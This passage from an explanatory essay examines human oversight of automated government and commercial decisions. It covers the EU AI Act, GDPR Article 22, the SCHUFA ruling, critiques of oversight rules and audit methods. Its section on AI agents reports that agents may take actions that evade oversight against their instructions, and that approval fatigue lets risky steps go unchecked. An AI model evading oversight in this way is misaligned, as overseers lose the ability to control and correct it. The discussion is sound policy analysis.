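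| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or override its output | About 90% of bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it |
| 4(e) | Stop the system safely | The supervisor has to notice the problem in time |

These clauses require only that supervisors be able to do these things, whether or not they succeed. Providers also lack some of the information that supervisors need. For example, the developer of a fraud model can report its hit rate and false alarm rate, but only the office that uses the model can find out how common fraud is among its own requests.

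The European Commission's *Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the systems. They must choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Neither article specifies how much time a supervisor needs for each case, or mentions performance targets like those that led Robodebt employees to approve false debts.

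Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum work. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, both will confirm 4% of them when their mistakes are independent, but 20% when the second reviewer always copies the first. The European Data Protection Supervisor therefore distinguishes reviewers who work in parallel, without seeing each other's answers, from those who work in sequence. Even parallel reviewers may make the same mistake if two faces look very alike.

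### The only bias in the Act

Laux and Ruschemeier point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names. As far as they know, no earlier EU law explicitly mentioned a cognitive bias.

This is a problem because people also give machines too little weight. The earlier radiologist put the odds of illness at 1 to 4 and saw a machine's output with a likelihood ratio of 16, which makes the correct probability of illness 80%. A radiologist who gives the output a quarter of its proper weight, roughly what Agarwal's radiologists did, reaches only 33%. If a warning about automation bias halved that weight again, the estimate would fall to 26%. The Act has no matching clause about automation neglect, so a supervisor could follow the warning and make worse decisions.

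Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the wrong organisation. Article 14 makes the provider responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias, but the bias occurs at the deployer, where workload and motivation contribute to it. The bias would also be hard to prove in court, because showing that an officer relied too much on a machine requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody knows it. They suggest that the technical standards being written for the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the draft standard prEN 18229-1 is meant to put the Act's rules on logging, transparency and human oversight into practice.

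Delays to such standards are one reason the duties do not apply yet. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a statement by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), the high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, those intended for public authorities, such as benefits offices, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

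### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

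Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, found restrictions on solely automated decisions in 20 of 41 policy documents from around the world. The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could avoid the restriction by having somebody sign each decision. Regulators have tried to close this loophole. Under European guidance, a person's involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and the UK's data protection regulator says a decision can still count as automated if a person has "rubber-stamped" it.

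In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, but the agency would not reveal how it weighted the information. It said that its clients made the decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

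The Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could say it had decided nothing, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it.

The case was about a score from an outside agency, so it does not settle when an office's own reviewers count as a formality. But it suggests that the machine is effectively making the decisions if the outcome would almost never have been different without the reviewer.

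### Deference or a good machine?

A high rate of agreement with an automated tool does not show that human review is a formality. An audit cited by EDPS found that Spanish police officers followed VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred to the tool, or they may have checked each case and found the tool usually right.

To tell the two apart, an auditor needs to know which decisions were correct. Suppose that two benefits offices each use a model to decide 1,000 requests, and that reviewers in both accept 95% of its decisions:

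| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Model's decisions that are right | 960 | 800 |
| Decisions that reviewers overrule | 50 | 50 |
| Model's mistakes that reviewers correct | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Right decisions that reviewers overturn | 20 of 960 (2%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Final decisions that are right | 970 | 770 |

Reviewers in Office A catch most of the model's mistakes. Reviewers in Office B overrule right and wrong decisions equally often. They would do as well by picking 50 files at random to overrule, and the office would make fewer mistakes without them.

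An auditor would need to check only the 50 overruled decisions and a random 100 of the 950 accepted ones, rather than all 1,000 requests. Among the accepted decisions checked, the auditor should find about one mistake in Office A and 20 in Office B.

Outcomes show whether reviewers help, but not whether they thought for themselves. To check that, the office can record reviewers' opinions before they see the model's decisions. Suppose reviewers are right on 70% of requests, the model is right on 96%, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's. Their first opinions will match the model's decisions 68% of the time. If they end up accepting 95% of its decisions, they must be giving up their own opinions in most of the cases where they disagree with it.

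These officers would usually be right to defer to the model, because it would be right in 91% of their disagreements. They can make accurate decisions by deferring or give claimants a truly human decision, but will seldom do both. A law that requires meaningful human review may therefore make decisions less accurate when the machine is much better than its reviewers.

### Green's case against oversight rules

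Green argues that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good:

1. The rules let governments use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably provide that oversight.
3. The rules therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them.
4. When an algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the mistake.

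There is good evidence that governments and courts cite human oversight to justify the use of algorithms. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed judges to use risk scores in sentencing because judges could decide how much weight to give them. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the agency that screens reports of child neglect said its algorithm would have few unintended harmful effects because employees were willing to use their own discretion.

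The evidence on whether people can oversee algorithms is more mixed than Green suggests. He cites a study in which London police judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate, but he acknowledges that employees in Allegheny County overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Much of the evidence of bad overrides, including the later bail study, comes from tasks where the algorithm was better than most of the people. This is a reason not to let people overrule the algorithm, but it does little to show that the algorithm was too flawed to use. In experiments where people were better than the algorithm, the two together usually did better than either alone. Green's argument is strongest for algorithms whose flaws the supervisor cannot see, such as a model that is unfair to a group that makes up only a few of each officer's cases.

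Whether the rules legitimise bad systems also depends on what governments would do if the rules did not exist. Some would abandon a controversial algorithm, but others would use it without human oversight. In the court cases, judges accepted human discretion as a safeguard, but this does not show that they would otherwise have banned the scores.

The EDPS supports the claim about blame by comparing supervisors to pilots. Investigators often attribute a crash to "pilot error" when poor training or a badly designed cockpit contributed to it. If an officer misses a fraud after approving 300 requests in a day, the office should ask who set that workload.

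Green proposes institutional oversight of government algorithms, rather than letting them decide alone or banning them altogether. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that the algorithm improves people's decisions and that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. Adding a supervisor would not make an algorithm acceptable if it is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights.

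This would have forced DWP to find out how common fraud is before it relied on its model. But a test before launch cannot show how officers will behave after a year of nearly perfect results, or after the developer retrains the model. Institutional oversight therefore also needs repeated testing after launch. Public reviewers may also struggle to judge technical evidence, so an agency might satisfy them with a polished report.

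### Other reasons to keep a person

Oversight has purposes besides accuracy. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat reducing risk as its main objective but also list accountability, human autonomy and trustworthiness. Green accepts part of this case, agreeing that some decisions need a person to weigh their ethics and context, and he cites research in which people found it dehumanising to be judged by an algorithm. However, human review does little for a claimant's dignity if the officer signs the refusal without reading the file.

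Letting people contest decisions may work better than reviewing every case. Suppose 100 of an office's 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 30% of wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 5% of the others do, the office will get 75 appeals, 30 of them justified. The reviewer then finds a mistake in 40% of files instead of 10%, which makes it easier to stay alert. Claimants can also supply facts that the model lacked. But the other 70 wrongly refused claimants get no help. Green points out that many people do not know they can ask for human review or lack the means to, and that those who succeed may already have suffered harm.

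Sterz and colleagues argue that oversight can work if the supervisor meets four conditions. Earlier cases show what happens when one is missing:

- **Causal power:** the supervisor can change the system or its effects. Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides could not.
- **Access to knowledge:** the supervisor knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it. An officer who has never learned the local fraud rate may not.
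- **Self-control:** the supervisor can choose an action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention. Hours of uneventful driving make that difficult.
- **Fitting intentions:** the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. Robodebt employees had targets that rewarded them for approving debts quickly.

The researchers link the first three conditions to moral responsibility. Someone who lacks the power, the knowledge or the self-control to prevent a harm is not morally responsible for it. This partly answers the worry about blame, since an agency that withholds any of the three cannot fairly blame the supervisor.

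The conditions are more useful for diagnosing failures than for predicting success. Knowing "enough" about the risk includes most of what people find difficult, such as estimating base rates and noticing that a machine has changed. Intentions are also hard to regulate, and Articles 14 and 26 do not mention them. The EDPS describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending, some of whom received AI recommendations. They were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

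The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published its guidance in September 2025 and says it is not a legal interpretation. The guidance recommends giving human supervisors enough time, training them on examples of the system's failures, and protecting them from punishment for overriding it. It also recommends regular external audits of how far supervisors rely on the system. When they rely on it heavily, the organisation should presume that the system is making the decisions, even if a person signs them.

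The guidance also describes a proposal by Laux to build distrust of supervisors into institutions. Organisations would have to justify using a system, rotate its supervisors, involve several people in decisions, and test their oversight and publish the results. This is close to Green's proposal, but it keeps the human supervisor and allows for their possible failure.

### When the machine is an agent

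Supervising an AI agent, which carries out many steps by itself, is harder than checking one recommendation. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) objects that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and stop or reverse its actions. A stop button does not help if the agent has already published private data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* adds that agents may take actions that evade oversight even when their instructions forbid it.

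Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that using agents also erodes the skills needed to supervise them. Agents ask for permission so often that users stop reading the requests, a problem called approval fatigue. Properly checking 200 requests a day, at two minutes each, would take nearly seven hours. Users also get less practice at the work itself and lose track of what the agent is doing. Beginners may never learn enough to take over. If developers train agents on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach the agents that bad actions are acceptable.

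This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, from chatbots, and from programmers' accounts of their own work. The fall in Polish doctors' detection rates after clinics introduced AI fits the argument, but nobody has yet followed supervisors of agents for years to measure how much skill they lose. The risk of approval fatigue is easier to accept because it follows from the number of requests.

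Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add pauses at important moments and interfaces that help users regain their understanding of the task. They want employers to train people to recognise fatigue, rotate supervisors and preserve their skills. An employer could combine these measures by letting the agent take harmless, reversible steps without asking, and saving the supervisor's attention for payments, deletions and publication.

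### What a regulator could require as proof

A regulator could start with the decisions that supervisors overrule, because these are the only ones that oversight changes. If there are two options and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, oversight improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the earlier example, 30 of Office A's 50 overrides (60%) were right. With so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, so the office has not yet shown that its reviewers help. If 120 of 200 were right, the range would be 53% to 67%, which is convincing evidence that they do. An office that overrides 5% of decisions would need about 4,000 decisions to reach 200 overrides. If some mistakes do more harm than others, the regulator should weight the overrides accordingly.

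A reviewer who correctly overruled one decision in a year would pass this test even if they missed nearly every other mistake. The regulator therefore also needs a random sample of decisions the reviewer accepted, investigated by people who do not know what the machine or the reviewer decided. This shows how many mistakes reviewers miss and whether those mistakes mainly affect one group of claimants. Planted errors can supplement the sample when real ones are rare.

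The office should also report how many cases each reviewer handles, how long they spend on each one, what targets they have and how often managers reverse their overrides. These figures can show that oversight is impossible, for example when a reviewer has 40 seconds to read a 30-page file, but they cannot prove that it works. The office should repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model, and at different times in a shift.

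Some decisions, such as which of two families needs a home more, have no agreed right answer. For these decisions, the regulator could give the same files to several reviewers, show only some of them the machine's recommendation, and check whether the reviewers can give reasons that address each family's circumstances.

If an office cannot show that its reviewers improve decisions, the regulator could presume that the decisions are automated. The office would then have to justify using the machine based on the machine's own record, and give everyone affected the Article 22 rights that apply to automated decisions. It could move its reviewers to appeals, where they would see more mistakes and hear from the people concerned.
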